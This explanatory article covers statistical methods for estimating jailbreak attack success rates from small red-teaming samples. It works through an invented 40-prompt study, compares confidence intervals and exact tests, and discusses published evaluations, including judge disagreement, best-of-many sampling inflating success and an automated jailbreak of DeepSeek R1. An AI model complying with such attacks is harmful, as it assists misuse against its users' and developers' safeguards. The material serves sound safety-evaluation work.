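# Statistical inference for attack success rates from small samples

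## What does an attack success rate from a few dozen prompts estimate?

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack trials in which a language model did what the attacker wanted. It comes from red teaming, in which developers and outside researchers try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. They often cite it as evidence that one model is safer than another, or that a new safeguard works. Many of these rates are based on a few dozen trials, and with so few, chance alone can easily move a rate by ten percentage points.

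A trial is one prompt or conversation run once against one model and scored as a success or failure for the attacker. The judge that scores it may be a person, a program or another model. The trials run with the attack form the attack arm, and the comparison trials run without it form the control arm.

Samples stay small largely because trials take money and labour. *SIR* (2026), a paper on automated red teaming of computer-use agents (models that operate a computer on a user's behalf), reports that running 50 hand-crafted cases costs about $150 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $250 for Opus 4.8. Each round of feedback to improve the attack costs the same amount again. The paper also acknowledges that 50 cases leave the absolute rates imprecise.

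A control arm measures how often the judged behaviour occurs without the attack, and that rate can be high. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues discuss an earlier evaluation by Chu and colleagues, which used 160 supposedly harmful prompts. When the prompts were sent without any attack, 31% were counted as successes on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% on Vicuna 7B. An attack that scored 50% on Vicuna would therefore have added nothing, but without a control, a reader would have credited it with those successes. The rates were high partly because no sensible policy would forbid a model to answer some of the prompts, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps.

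### An invented study

Suppose researchers write 40 requests that a model should refuse. Before the first run, they decide to put 30 in the attack arm and 10 in the control arm, and they assign the requests at random. Each prompt runs once, in one arm only, under the same model settings, and one judge scores all 40 responses. The model complies with 12 of the 30 attack prompts and 1 of the 10 control prompts, so the observed rates are 40% and 10%.

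Those percentages describe 40 responses. The researchers want to know the true rate in each arm, meaning the share of trials that would succeed if they could run trials of the same kind forever. They can't observe that rate, so they use the observed rate as an estimate. The two can differ because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a prompt that succeeds on one run may fail on the next, and because the researchers would have written different requests on another day. The statistical question is how far apart the two rates might be.

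### The binomial model

The usual starting point is the binomial model. If each of n trials succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of exactly k successes is

P(X = k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials succeed. With a true attack rate of exactly 40%, the chance of getting exactly 12 successes in 30 is only 14.7%. Most repeats of the study would give some other count. About 96% of them would land between 7 and 17 successes, which is to say between an observed 23% and an observed 57%. Ten control trials pin down even less: a true rate of 2% produces exactly one success in about 17% of studies, and a true rate of 25% does so in about 19%.

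The binomial model makes three assumptions that a red-teaming study can break. First, the number of trials must not depend on the results, so the model doesn't apply if a researcher keeps adding prompts until the attack looks strong. Second, the trials must be independent, which is doubtful when the prompts are near copies of one another. Third, every trial must have the same probability of success. This can hold even when some requests are more likely to succeed than others. If the researchers draw each prompt independently at random from a large pool and run it once, every trial's probability of success before the draw is the average over the pool, so the formula holds.

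### Intervals, tests and errors

A confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a fixed rule. For 12 successes in 30, one common 95% rule gives roughly 25% to 58%. A rule's coverage is the share of repeated studies in which its range contains the true rate. If a hundred teams each ran the attack arm afresh and used a rule with 95% coverage, about 95 of their ranges would contain the true rate, but no team would know whether its own range did.

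Over many studies, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. Reading this interval as a 95% probability that the true rate lies between 25% and 58% is a mistake, because a probability for this one range would require further assumptions about which rates were plausible beforehand. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found such misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

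A null hypothesis is a claim that researchers assume for the sake of a test, usually that there is no effect. In the invented study, the natural null hypothesis is that the attack makes no difference, so both arms have the same true rate. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting data that deviate from it at least as much as the observed data.

Suppose the null hypothesis is the model developer's claim that this attack succeeds 20% of the time. If the claim were true, 12 or more successes in 30 trials would occur with probability 0.0095, or about once in a hundred studies. This is a one-sided p-value because it counts only unusually high numbers of successes. It measures how unusual the data would be if the developer were right, not the probability that the developer is right.

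Any rule for acting on p-values can lead to two kinds of error. Suppose the researchers decide in advance to reject the developer's figure if the p-value is 0.05 or less, which here means 11 or more successes. If the true rate is 20%, they will see 11 or more in 2.6% of studies and reject a correct claim, which is a false positive, or type I error. If the true rate is 40%, they will see 10 or fewer in 29% of studies and fail to reject a wrong claim, which is a false negative, or type II error. The remaining 71% is the test's power to detect a true rate of 40%. Because a study of this size can miss even an attack twice as effective as claimed, a failure to reject is weak evidence by itself that the developer's figure is correct.

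### A rate of what?

This arithmetic assumes that there is a well-defined true rate to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues, in a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, argue that often there isn't one, because the researchers never specified it. They start with a medical example. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on standard care, a doctor who calls the treatment better is treating those percentages as evidence about patients outside the trial. But if the trial had measured survival at two years in one group and at three in the other, a larger sample would not make the comparison valid.

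For an ASR, Chouldechova and colleagues say, the population quantity exists only once the researchers have written down a threat model, which has three parts:

- a success criterion, which settles what kind of response would count as the undesirable behaviour if an ideal judge looked at it;
- a distribution of goals, which settles what sort of requests the attacker brings and how often;
- the conditions, such as the attacker's access to the model, resources and information.

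The researchers' prompts stand in for the distribution of goals, and their judge stands in for the ideal one. Two attack success rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the quantities they estimate and if each rate estimates its own quantity accurately.

The success criterion can matter more than anything else in the study. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests each. The paper reports that all the judges scored the same responses. For one attack, a judge that only checked for the absence of stock refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), while a judge that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 4 (2.7%). Of 50 final responses examined, 31 only translated the request back into English. As the paper points out, such a disagreement does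 not by itself prove either judge wrong, because "did not refuse" and "gave real help" are different events with different true rates.

Two studies can report the same percentage but estimate different quantities. Suppose a second team also reports 12 successes in 30, but its attacker gets five tries at each request, and a request counts as a success if any try works. The first team's 40% estimates how often a single attempt succeeds, while the second team's estimates how often at least one of five does. If every attempt in the second study had the same independent chance p of success, then 1 − (1 − p)^5 = 0.4, and p is about 9.7%. At the other extreme, 12 of the requests might succeed on every attempt and 18 on none, which would make the single-attempt rate 40%. The second team's published figure is compatible with any single-attempt rate between these two. Strictly, that figure is a rate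 per request rather than per trial, but published papers call both an ASR.

Chouldechova and colleagues critique a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The first figure came from the best of 392 responses per request and the second from a single response. With 392 independent tries, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 0.98 probability of succeeding at least once. The team also tested Llama 2 7B Chat by sending it the 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues with no attack, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. At least one of the 50 responses counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best attack in the original evaluation had scored 88%, under a slightly different judge.

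A control arm must therefore get as many attempts as the attack arm. Nguyen and colleagues found that, according to the stricter judge, Llama 2 complied with none of their 50 unmodified requests when each was sent once, but with half of them when each was sent 100 times. Some developers now publish success rates for both single and repeated attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 on one benchmark, where attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the rate within 15 attempts would be about 3.0%. The attempts therefore probably did not all have that independent chance, and neither published rate can replace the other.

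What an attack success rate estimates also depends on the choice of attack. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tried one attack family with three prompt templates against Mistral-7B. The best single template reached 69%, while the three templates' combined coverage was 88%. A study that runs only one template therefore estimates the success rate of that template, not of the whole attack family.

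The point about attempts follows from probability and is hard to dispute. ASRs still have some value, though, and Chouldechova and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They exempt red teaming that aims only to show that a failure can happen, and one correctly judged success in the invented study would be enough to show that. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, Kaur (2026) agrees that a harm rate depends on the procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling as well as on the model. But she holds that evaluations are informative about specific propositions, and that researchers should state which. The invented study also allows a better comparison than one made across papers, because its two arms share a judge, a pool of requests and a single attempt per prompt. It estimates something narrow but definite, at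 least once the researchers have said which requests they mean to generalise to.

### These prompts or prompts like them

The 40% could describe either how often the attack works on these 30 prompts or how often it would work on prompts of this kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction for ordinary benchmarks. It calls performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set "generalized accuracy."

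The best guess is 40% for both questions, but the uncertainty differs. *Beyond the Singular* (2025), a paper on benchmark scores, treats the data as the result of two random steps. Each prompt first gets its own probability of success, drawn from some distribution, and the model's response then succeeds with that probability. Only the second step matters for a question about these 30 prompts. In the extreme case, where 12 prompts always succeed and 18 never do, rerunning the same 30 would give 12 successes every time, but a new set of 30 could give a quite different number. In a milder case, 15 of the prompts succeed 70% of the time and 15 succeed 10% of the time. The observed rate then has a standard deviation of 7.1 percentage points over reruns of the same prompts, against 8.9 points over fresh random draws from a pool with the same mix.

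The binomial model gives the second, larger figure. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the Keller paper, similarly explains that the simple method of treating each question's score as one random draw gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a particular set of questions without differing significantly on questions of that kind in general. The researchers would have to run each prompt repeatedly to tell the extreme case from the mild one or from a uniform 40%, because with one run per prompt all three can produce the same 12 successes.

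Most readers of a red-teaming result care about the second question, since real attackers aren't limited to the researchers' list. But the mathematics for answering it assumes that the prompts were drawn at random from a population, and researchers seldom choose them that way. Nguyen and colleagues used a 50-request subset that earlier work had selected from a larger benchmark to avoid near-duplicates. In the invented study, the researchers randomly assigned the 40 requests to arms, but they wrote the requests themselves, so "prompts like these" can mean little more than the prompts the same people would have written if they had continued.

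## Which interval should accompany a single success rate?

In the invented study, the model complied with 12 of 30 attack prompts and 1 of 10 control prompts. Several formulas can turn counts like these into 95% intervals. They nearly agree for the attack arm but differ widely for the control arm, where the formula in most introductory textbooks gives −9% to 29% and a better one gives 2% to 40%.

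### The Wald interval

Write x for the number of successes, n for the number of trials and p̂ = x/n for the observed rate. The textbook formula, the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The square root is the estimated standard error, which measures how far the observed rate typically falls from the true rate over repeated studies. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution (the bell curve), which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The formula treats the observed rate as normally distributed, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. In the attack arm the estimated standard error is 8.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from 22.5% to 57.5%.

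In the control arm, the same formula gives an interval of −8.6% to 28.6%, even though a success rate can't be negative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that one limit falls outside the range from 0 to 1 whenever the observed success rate or failure rate is above zero but below 1/(1 + n/1.96²). With 10 trials this happens at one or two successes, and with 30 trials at one, two or three. The problem is worse with zero successes, because the estimated standard error is then also zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0% however few trials there were. A researcher who saw three refusals in three control prompts would have to report a true rate of exactly zero, with no uncertainty.

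Cutting off the negative part does not repair the coverage. Suppose the true control rate is 10% and each study runs ten trials. In 35% of studies, no trial will succeed, and the interval will shrink to zero and miss the true rate. In another 0.2%, five or more trials will succeed, and the whole interval will lie above 10%. An interval with a stated (nominal) level of 95% therefore contains the true rate in only 65% of such studies.

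The Wald interval can also have poor coverage when the true rate is far from zero. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the exact coverage of the 95% Wald interval for many sample sizes and true rates. At a true rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 trials, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. At a true rate of 20%, it is 94.6% with 30 trials but 92.8% with 98, so a larger study can have worse coverage than a smaller one.

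These jumps occur because successes come in whole numbers. Coverage at a given true rate is the total probability of all the counts whose intervals contain that rate, and a tiny change in the rate can remove a count from the total. Brown and colleagues found that with 100 trials, coverage is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% and 91.1% at 10.7%. Coverage drops because six successes give an upper Wald limit of 10.65%, so the interval contains the first rate but not the second, and more than 4% of studies at these rates end with exactly six successes.

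Brown and colleagues looked at 11 popular textbooks and found warnings to use the formula only under certain conditions, such as at least 5 (or 10) expected successes and as many expected failures. With 40 trials and a true rate of 50%, both expected counts are 20, yet coverage is only 91.9%. Researchers also can't check a condition that depends on the true rate, because that rate is what they are trying to estimate. The formula is still common, and Bowyer and colleagues list several recent works on language models that recommend or use it, including the report on Meta's Llama 3 models.

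### The Wilson interval

The interval Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927 differs from the Wald interval only in its standard error. The Wald interval computes one standard error from the observed rate and uses it to test every candidate for the true rate. Wilson's interval uses the standard error that each candidate p implies, √(p(1 − p)/n). A score test divides the gap between the observed rate and p by this standard error, and rejects p at the 5% level if the result is beyond ±1.96. The Wilson interval is the set of all candidates that the score test does not reject.

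The observed rate in the attack arm is 40%. If the true rate were 25%, the standard error would be 7.9 points and the gap of 15 points would be 1.90 standard errors, so the interval includes 25%. If the true rate were 24%, the standard error would be 7.8 points and the gap would be 2.05 standard errors, so the interval excludes 24%. The lower limit is therefore between 24% and 25%.

To find both limits exactly, write z for 1.96 and look for the rates that are only just acceptable:

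(p̂ − p)² = z² × p(1 − p)/n.

Multiplying out and collecting the powers of p gives a quadratic equation,

(n + z²)p² − (2x + z²)p + x²/n = 0,

and its two solutions are the limits of the interval:

p = [x + z²/2 ± z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²).

With z² = 3.84, the interval for the attack arm is (13.92 ± 5.60)/33.84, or 24.6% to 57.7%. The interval for the control arm is (2.92 ± 2.67)/13.84, or 1.8% to 40.4%.

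The upper limit for the control arm is 12 points higher than Wald's. If the true control rate were 40%, the standard error for ten trials would be 15.5 points, and an observed 10% would be 1.94 standard errors away, which is not quite far enough to reject 40%. The Wald formula uses the standard error implied by the observed 10%, which is only 9.5 points, so the same 30-point gap easily rules out 40%.

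The Wilson interval is centred on (x + z²/2)/(n + z²) rather than on the observed rate. This is the rate a researcher would get after adding 1.92 imaginary successes and 1.92 imaginary failures to the data. It is also a weighted average of the observed rate and one half, with a weight of z²/(n + z²) on one half. That weight is 11% for the attack arm's 30 trials and 28% for the control arm's 10, so the centres are 41.1% and 21.1%.

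This pull towards one half arises because the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) is largest when p is one half. Candidate rates on the side of the observed rate nearer to one half have more expected scatter, so they are harder to reject and the interval extends further in that direction. This does not assume that attacks tend to work half the time, and the rates to report are still 40% and 10%.

A Wilson interval always stays between 0 and 1 and never has zero width. For 0 successes in 10 attempts, it runs from 0% to 27.8%.

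### Exact and Bayesian intervals

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, does without the normal curve and works directly with binomial probabilities. Its limits, p_L and p_U, solve

P(X ≥ x, if the true rate is p_L) = 0.025 and P(X ≤ x, if the true rate is p_U) = 0.025.

The 95% Clopper–Pearson limits for the attack arm are 22.7% and 59.4%. If the true rate were 22.7%, 2.5% of studies this size would see 12 or more successes, and if it were 59.4%, 2.5% would see 12 or fewer. Software computes the limits from the beta distribution. For x successes in n attempts, the lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of Beta(x, n − x + 1), and the upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of Beta(x + 1, n − x). With no successes the lower limit is 0, and with no failures the upper limit is 1. As long as the binomial model holds, the interval will contain the true rate in at least 95% of studies, whatever that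 rate is.

Alan Agresti and Brent Coull proposed a simpler recipe in 1998. It keeps the form of the Wald interval but starts from Wilson's centre. With ñ = n + z² and p̃ = (x + z²/2)/ñ, the interval is

p̃ ± 1.96 × √(p̃(1 − p̃)/ñ).

Because z²/2 is close to 2, a researcher can add two successes and two failures to the data and apply the textbook formula. Brown and colleagues point out that the Agresti-Coull interval is never shorter than Wilson's. Its limits can also fall slightly outside the range from 0 to 1.

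A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible true rate was before the study. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the distribution after the data, called the posterior, is Beta(x + a, n − x + b). The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the posterior. Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior, a = b = 1, under which all true rates are equally plausible. Brown and colleagues prefer the Jeffreys prior, a = b = ½, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. A researcher who accepts the prior and the binomial model may say that the true rate lies in the interval with 95% probability, which an ordinary confidence interval does not permit. Statisticians call this a credible interval, but they can still compare it with the other intervals by how often each contains the true rate over repeated studies.

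The table applies all six rules to the same counts, with limits in percent. The Jeffreys limits are those Brown and colleagues tabulate, with the lower limit set to zero when there are no successes. The last column gives each rule's exact coverage for a ten-prompt arm with a true rate of 10%.

| Interval | 12 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Coverage, 10 trials, true rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 22.5 to 57.5 | −8.6 to 28.6 | 0 to 0 | 65.0% |
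| Wilson | 24.6 to 57.7 | 1.8 to 40.4 | 0 to 27.8 | 93.0% |
| Agresti-Coull | 24.6 to 57.7 | −0.4 to 42.6 | −4.3 to 32.1 | 93.0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 22.7 to 59.4 | 0.3 to 44.5 | 0 to 30.8 | 98.7% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 24.5 to 57.8 | 2.3 to 41.3 | 0.2 to 28.5 | 93.0% |
| Beta, Jeffreys prior | 24.0 to 57.8 | 1.1 to 38.1 | 0 to 21.7 | 98.7% |

In the attack arm, no two rules differ by much more than two percentage points at either limit, so the choice hardly matters. In the control arm, the upper limit ranges from 28.6% to 44.5%, or from 38.1% to 44.5% without the Wald interval, which is unsuitable for ten trials. The coverage column shows coverage at a single true rate, and the ranking of the rules can change at other rates.

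### Testing the intervals by simulation

Bowyer and colleagues tested five kinds of interval on simulated evaluations, where the true rate is known. Their position paper for the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference is about model accuracy on small benchmarks, but the same mathematics applies to attack success. They drew 100 true rates at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and for each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 trials). On every dataset they computed each interval at 100 nominal levels between 80% and 99.5%, and they counted how often it contained the true rate. They repeated the whole simulation five times with fresh random numbers, and the resulting coverage figures had standard errors of about a tenth of a percentage point or less.

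Even in the largest datasets, with 100 trials each, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The shortfall is much larger in smaller samples. For ten trials, with true rates spread evenly in the same way, the Wald interval's average coverage is 77% by exact calculation.

The bootstrap also did badly. This method resamples the study's results with replacement thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the resampled rates as the interval. If all ten attempts fail, every resample also contains ten failures, so the interval has zero width. The Wilson interval and the Beta interval with a uniform prior had coverage close to the nominal level at all four sample sizes, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval for a single rate. They accept that the Wald interval works well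 with thousands of trials but decline to name a sample size at which it becomes safe.

The simulation is stronger evidence for the Wilson interval than for the Bayesian one, because it drew its true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian interval assumes as its prior. When the two match, a 95% credible interval is mathematically guaranteed to have an average coverage of exactly 95% at any sample size. The paper's additional runs are more informative because they kept the uniform prior but clustered the true rates around 50%, 83% or 17%. In those runs, the Bayesian intervals were too wide when there were few trials, which is at least a cautious error, and the problem faded as the data grew.

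Average coverage over all true rates can also hide poor coverage at particular rates. This matters for control arms, where a well-behaved model should have a true rate close to zero.

### Guaranteed coverage or coverage on average

The Wilson interval has its own weakness when the true rate is close to zero. Suppose the true control rate is just under 1.8% and each study runs ten trials. One success gives a lower Wilson limit of 1.8%, which narrowly excludes the true rate, and more successes give higher limits. The interval therefore contains the true rate only in studies with no successes, which make up 83.5% of the total. Running more trials does not remove this dip in coverage. Brown and colleagues show that with n trials the dip moves towards zero, to a true rate of about 0.18/n, and that coverage there settles at 83.8%. A matching dip occurs at true rates just below 100%.

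"Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion" adjusts the Wilson interval for small counts. It replaces the lower 95% limit with 0.051/n when there is one success and with 0.355/n when there are two. For 1 success in 10, this lowers the limit from 1.8% to 0.5%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval is guaranteed to have no such dips, but this makes it about 11% wider than the Wilson interval in the attack arm and about 15% wider in the control arm. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40. For larger samples, they find that the Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti-Coull intervals are similar, and they favour Agresti-Coull because it is the simplest.

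Several statisticians disagreed in comments published with the paper. George Casella objected to any interval that fails to keep its stated level, such as a 95% interval whose coverage falls below 95%. Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that too much coverage is better than too little. They added that a computer can search for intervals that are shorter than Clopper-Pearson but whose coverage still never falls below 95%. In their calculations for 25 trials, the Jeffreys interval was on average at most 2.5 percentage points shorter than these intervals.

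In their reply, Brown and colleagues observed that most statistical models are only approximately true, so in practice "95%" nearly always means "about 95%". They also read the same plot differently, saying that the guaranteed intervals could be 8% to 10% longer than the Jeffreys or Wilson interval, which they did not consider negligible. Agresti and Coull, who also commented, preferred the Wilson interval for practical work and their own for teaching.

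The reply is convincing for most red-teaming results, because the guarantee holds only if the binomial model does, and prompts that a few researchers wrote by hand fit that model loosely. It makes little sense to accept a wider interval for a 95% guarantee that rests on rough assumptions. The Wilson interval is therefore a sensible default for both arms of the invented study.

Guaranteed coverage matters more when someone will rely on one end of the interval, such as a developer who wants to state that an attack succeeds less than some percentage of the time. It also matters more when nearly all the trials end the same way, because the Wilson interval's coverage can dip in those cases. Clopper-Pearson is a reasonable choice in either situation, and most statistical software includes it. Researchers should pick the rule before they see the results, because choosing the most favorable of several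 intervals afterwards lowers the actual coverage of the one they report.

### When every trial ends the same way

Suppose the control arm had produced 0 successes in 10. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n trials is (1 − p)^n. A researcher can rule out every rate for which that chance is below 5%, and the largest rate that remains is

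p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an attack never succeeds in ten trials, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is 25.9%, so ten refusals in a row are compatible with a model that complies a quarter of the time. With no successes in 30 trials, the bound is 9.5%.

The rule of three approximates the same bound as 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p for small p. It gives 30% for ten trials and 10% for thirty, both slightly cautious. If every trial succeeds, the same argument gives a lower bound of 1 − 3/n.

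These are one-sided bounds, which put the whole 5% risk of error at one end. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval allows 2.5% at each end. After no successes in n trials, its upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or roughly 3.7/n. That is 30.8% for ten trials and 11.6% for thirty. The one-sided bound suits a researcher who planned from the start to report only how high the rate could be.

Switching to the one-sided bound after seeing a zero is a mistake. Suppose the true rate is 26% and a researcher reports the two-sided interval for every count except zero, where she uses the one-sided bound. In 4.9% of studies she will see no successes, and her upper bound of 25.9% will be too low. In another 2.4% she will see six or more, and her whole interval will be above the true rate. Her coverage is therefore 92.7%, although either rule would give at least 95% if she used it for every count.

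The Jeffreys interval also needs care when the count is zero. For 0 in 10, its upper limit of 21.7% is the lowest in the table apart from Wald's, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that it is too low. Their modified version uses the Clopper-Pearson limit of 30.8% instead.

A widely reported test from early 2025 had the opposite result. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania ran an automated attack on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They used 50 prompts drawn at random from HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful behaviours, and reported an attack success rate of 100%. Fortune (2025) wrote that the model had "failed every single test".

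When all 50 of 50 prompts succeed, the Wald interval is 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval is 92.9% to 100%, and Clopper-Pearson gives the same limits to one decimal place. The exact one-sided lower bound is 94.2%, which the rule of three approximates as 94%. Fifty prompts were therefore enough to support the main finding that this attack nearly always worked on requests of this kind, but not enough to show that it always works.

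Cisco's rate is the percentage of behaviours for which the team found a jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards. The interval therefore describes the whole automated search rather than a single attempt. The population is unusually clear because the prompts were drawn at random from a fixed list of 400 behaviours. If all 50 prompts were different and we are interested only in that list, a calculation for sampling without replacement gives a two-sided lower limit of 374 out of 400, or 93.5%. This is only slightly higher than the binomial figure because 50 prompts are a small part of the list.

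Futurism reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 96% in the same comparison, which would be 48 of 50. The Wilson interval for that count runs from 86.5% to 98.9% and overlaps considerably with the interval for DeepSeek R1. Judging whether the two models differ requires an interval for the difference between their rates, because overlap alone does not settle it.

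## How should attack and control be compared when their prompts differ?

In the invented study, the attack and control arms used different requests and had success rates of 40% and 10%. The risk difference, the attack arm's success rate minus the control arm's, is 30 percentage points. The researchers want to know whether chance alone could easily have produced a gap this large, and how large the true gap might be.

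| | Success | Failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack arm | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Control arm | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | 27 | 40 |

This is a two-by-two contingency table, and its row and column totals are called the margins. The tests in this section assume that the arms are independent, so a study that runs the same prompts in both arms needs other tests.

### Fisher's exact test

Suppose the attack makes no difference. Then 13 of the 40 requests were going to succeed whichever arm they were in, and chance only decided which ten requests went into the control arm. There are C(40, 10) = 847,660,528 ways to choose those ten. To get exactly k control successes, the choice must include k of the 13 successes and 10 − k of the 27 failures, so

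P(k) = C(13, k) × C(27, 10 − k) / C(40, 10).

This is the hypergeometric distribution. For one control success, the numerator is 13 × 4,686,825 = 60,928,725, and the probability is 0.0719. The same formula gives the probability of every table with these margins:

| Control successes | Attack successes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0.00995 |
| 1 (observed) | 12 | 0.07188 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.20429 |
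| 3 | 10 | 0.29962 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.24968 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.12257 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.03553 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.00592 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.00053 |
| 9 or 10 | 4 or 3 | 0.00002 |

The one-sided p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the attack, meaning zero or one control success, which is 0.00995 + 0.07188 = 0.082. A two-sided p-value also counts surprising results in the other direction, usually by adding the probability of every table that is no more probable than the observed one. Here, the tables with six or more control successes qualify. Their total probability is 0.042, so the two-sided p-value is 0.124.

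Some statisticians double the one-sided p-value instead, which gives 0.164. Frank Yates, who published the exact test in 1934 after Fisher suggested it to him, still defended doubling in 1984.

### The chi-square tests

Karl Pearson's chi-square test compares the observed counts with the counts to expect if both arms had the same rate. The overall rate is 13 in 40, so 30 attack trials should produce 9.75 successes and 10 control trials should produce 3.25. The expected failures are 20.25 and 6.75. Each observed count differs from its expected count by 2.25, and Pearson's statistic is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the expected count:

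χ² = 2.25² × (1/9.75 + 1/20.25 + 1/3.25 + 1/6.75) = 3.08.

In large samples with no true difference, this statistic follows the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.079.

Yates's continuity correction accounts for counts being whole numbers by subtracting 0.5 from each difference. This leaves 1.75, so the statistic falls to 1.86 and the p-value rises to 0.172.

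The three tests differ mainly in how much of the observed table's probability they count. Fisher's exact one-sided p-value of 0.082 includes all of it, which is 0.072. Pearson's test uses a smooth curve and measures the tail from the observed value, which in effect counts only about half of the table's probability, and half of Pearson's p-value is 0.040. The correction starts the tail earlier to include the rest, and half of the corrected p-value is 0.086, close to Fisher's 0.082. The corrected test therefore approximates the doubled Fisher value of 0.164. It is further from the usual two-sided Fisher value of 0.124 because the far tail of the hypergeometric distribution is smaller than the near one here.

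A common rule of thumb allows the chi-square test only if every expected count is at least 5. As Yates (1984) recounts in *Tests of Significance for 2 x 2 Contingency Tables*, Fisher put the rule in his 1925 textbook, and Yates considered it more doubtful for two-by-two tables than for larger ones. The expected number of control successes is 3.25, so under this rule the researchers would use Fisher's test instead.

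### Why Fisher's test rejects too rarely

Fisher's test keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level, and often far below it. With 13 successes in total, the two-sided p-value is 0.016 for zero control successes, 0.052 for six and 0.124 for one. No possible result gives a p-value between 0.016 and 0.05. A researcher who uses a 0.05 threshold therefore rejects only after zero or at least seven control successes, which happens 1.6% of the time rather than 5% when the true success rates are equal.

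The gaps between possible p-values fall in different places for other total numbers of successes. If both arms have a true rate of 30% and researchers repeat the study many times, letting the total vary, Fisher's test at the 5% level will reject in 2.8% of studies. A test with a false positive rate this far below 5% also misses more real effects than one with a rate closer to 5%.

The choice of test can decide the outcome of a study. *Analysis of 2x2 contingency tables* (Lydersen, 2018), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a trial in children with cardiac arrest. One of 34 children on a high dose of epinephrine survived for 24 hours, compared with 7 of 34 on the standard dose. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.054, while a test that does not fix both margins gives 0.028.

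### The dispute over fixing both margins

Fisher's calculation considers only tables with the same margins as the observed one. The researchers fixed the arm sizes at 30 and 10, but they did not decide that 13 trials would succeed. Studies that fix both margins are rare. In Fisher's own example, a woman who claimed she could taste whether the milk was poured before the tea had to sort eight cups, knowing there were four of each kind.

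In 1945, George Barnard proposed a test that fixes only the arm sizes. Suppose each arm has three trials, and all three succeed in one arm and none in the other. Under the null hypothesis, the probability of this table is 1 in 20 if the arm sizes and the total number of successes are both fixed, but at most 1 in 64 if only the arm sizes are fixed. Barnard's test seemed more powerful because the same data could count as stronger evidence under it.

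Yates had two replies. The first applies to experiments that assign subjects at random, as the invented study does. If the treatment has no effect, the number of subjects who will have the outcome is fixed before the assignment, though nobody knows it yet. The assignment is then the only source of chance in the comparison, and Fisher's test is exactly right for it.

His other reply covers samples from two separate populations, where nobody assigned anything. He argued that the total number of successes gives almost no information about whether the rates differ, but indicates how sensitive the comparison is. In his illustration, someone deals five cards from each of two packs, and players bet on whether the first five contain at least three more red cards than the second five. If each card is equally likely to be red or black, the probability is 5.5%. The dealer then mixes the ten cards and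 turns them face up, so that the players can count the reds but can't tell which pack each card came from. A player who ignores the count will lose money to one who uses it, because the probability is 10.3% with five reds, 2.4% with four or six, and zero with fewer than three or more than seven.

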